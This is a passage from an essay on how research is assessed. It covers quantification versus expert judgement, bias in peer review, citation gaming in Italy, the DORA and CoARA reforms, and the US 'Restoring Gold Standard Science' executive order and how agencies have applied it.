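Minimums, audits and construct validity all require judgement, which has risks of its own. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turned to strict calculation because outsiders did not trust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed rules for comparing the costs and benefits of dams and canals while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies were attacking its decisions. French state engineers, whose elite position was secure, could rely more on their own discretion.

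Numbers can hide a choice inside a calculation, but the best argument for them is that people can check them. A rejected applicant can check whether a rival has more publications, but not whether a committee really found the rival more "promising".

Studies of expert judgement support the worry. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined 1995 applications to Sweden's medical research council for research posts. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score for competence, and applicants with links to a committee member scored higher than their records justified. In an experiment that Jürgen Huber and colleagues published in 2022, reviewers assessed the same finance paper under different names. Of those who saw only the name of its Nobel-winning author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only his little-known co-author's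 name.

Replacing discretion with numbers doesn't cure favouritism either, as Italy shows. Around 2011, partly to curb favouritism in academic careers, Italy introduced a national qualification that relied on publication and citation thresholds. Alberto Baccini and colleagues (2019) then found a marked rise in the share of citations to Italian research that came from Italy, which they attributed to strategic citing. Citation thresholds still leave room for favouritism because friends can cite each other. Even a measure that people game can deserve some weight, so it seems better to use numbers to question a committee's decisions than to let either the numbers or the committee decide alone. A committee may be right to pass over the most cited applicant, but it should have to explain why.

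### DORA and CoARA

The best-known attempt to reduce the role of numbers in judging science is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drew up in 2012. It recommends that institutions not judge papers or people by a journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. A few heavily cited papers can produce a high average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular paper. DORA also recommends that assessors consider a paper's content and count other work, such as datasets and software, but it doesn't oppose all metrics.

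Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) go further by signing an agreement, published in 2022, to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement by other researchers, supported by numbers. They also promise to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and to avoid using university rankings to assess researchers.

Peer review is attractive because splitting a paper into three doesn't raise a reader's opinion of it, but reading takes time. Giovanni Abramo argued in 2024 that the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) is wrong to prioritize peer review everywhere, because citation-based methods can be more suitable for large-scale assessments in some fields. The reforms can also create new targets for gaming. Some funders now ask for a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. This format rewards applicants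 who write well about themselves or use a language model to write for them.

Signing also takes little effort, and a university can advertise its signature while its committees still look up impact factors. CoARA's members have until the end of 2027, or five years after joining, to show that they have reviewed their criteria, so in late 2026 it is too early to tell whether the agreement has changed much.

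### The American order on "gold standard science"

In the United States, by contrast, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, requires government science to meet nine standards. The work must be reproducible, transparent, collaborative, built around hypotheses that could prove false, subject to unbiased peer review, and free of conflicts of interest. Researchers must also be open about error and uncertainty, question their own assumptions, and accept negative results.

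Few scientists would object to that list. The order differs from DORA and CoARA mainly in who applies the standards. Each agency head picks a "senior appointee", who in practice may be a political appointee, to run the process for handling alleged violations. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process but doesn't have to. Unless another law requires otherwise, the process is the "sole and exclusive means" of dealing with violations, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

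The order doesn't replace any particular metric, and it has led to new ones. According to FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, the White House has told agencies in its guidance to develop standardised measures of how well they follow the nine standards, and to report every year by 1 September. Process standards can become targets just as results can. A count of shared datasets or reported negative results could rise without any improvement in the science, for instance if an agency divided one dataset into ten.

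*Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order as reinforcing established principles of good conduct and accused critics of caring more about their preferred policies. Kratsios also said that appointees who represent the people should help direct taxpayer-funded research. A fellow of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order for confronting the "reproducibility crisis" (*Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*). Two professors, David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, replied in *Science* that the order lets political appointees override the conclusions of government scientists. The journal's editor, Holden Thorp, shared the worry but thought scientists had invited trouble by reacting slowly and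 defensively to criticism.

WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* found that the first formal plans from nine agencies largely reinforced policies they already had. Agencies' later actions in the order's name are more worrying. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) describe several cases in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*. The government cited the order when it shut down climate.gov, a public site about climate science, but did not say which standard the site had broken. Since November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" on its website, arguing that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link.

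That second argument shows how someone can game a standard of scepticism. No number of studies can rule out every possibility, so an official can reject any finding by demanding certainty, and can choose when to do so. Gehrke and Pacenza openly oppose the policy and selected their examples, but the quoted words are the agency's own.

In 2026 the president also used the label in an order called "Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans", which sought to cut the number of recommended vaccines. According to KFF Health News' *Kennedy Promised 'Radical Transparency' and 'Gold-Standard Science.' Trump's Vaccine Order Promotes Neither*, the order offered no new research to support this. The Environmental Protection Agency has replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the office of its politically appointed head. In *EPA’s research efforts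 are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, Graham (2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration's priorities influence the agency's research.

The clearest check so far has come from outside the order. The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda* reports that in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the energy secretary had skirted the law by assembling a small group of like-minded scientists to write a report that played down the consensus on climate change. Such a group is hard to reconcile with "unbiased peer review", but under the order, only the department's own process could have decided whether it broke that standard.

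The order was still in force in the summer of 2026, when the White House budget office proposed a new rule. Gehrke and Pacenza say the rule would let political appointees reject science that doesn't fit the administration's priorities. The comment period closed in July. Late in the year, the news service that published Taylor's article reported that decisions about White House control over science grants were waiting for Congress.
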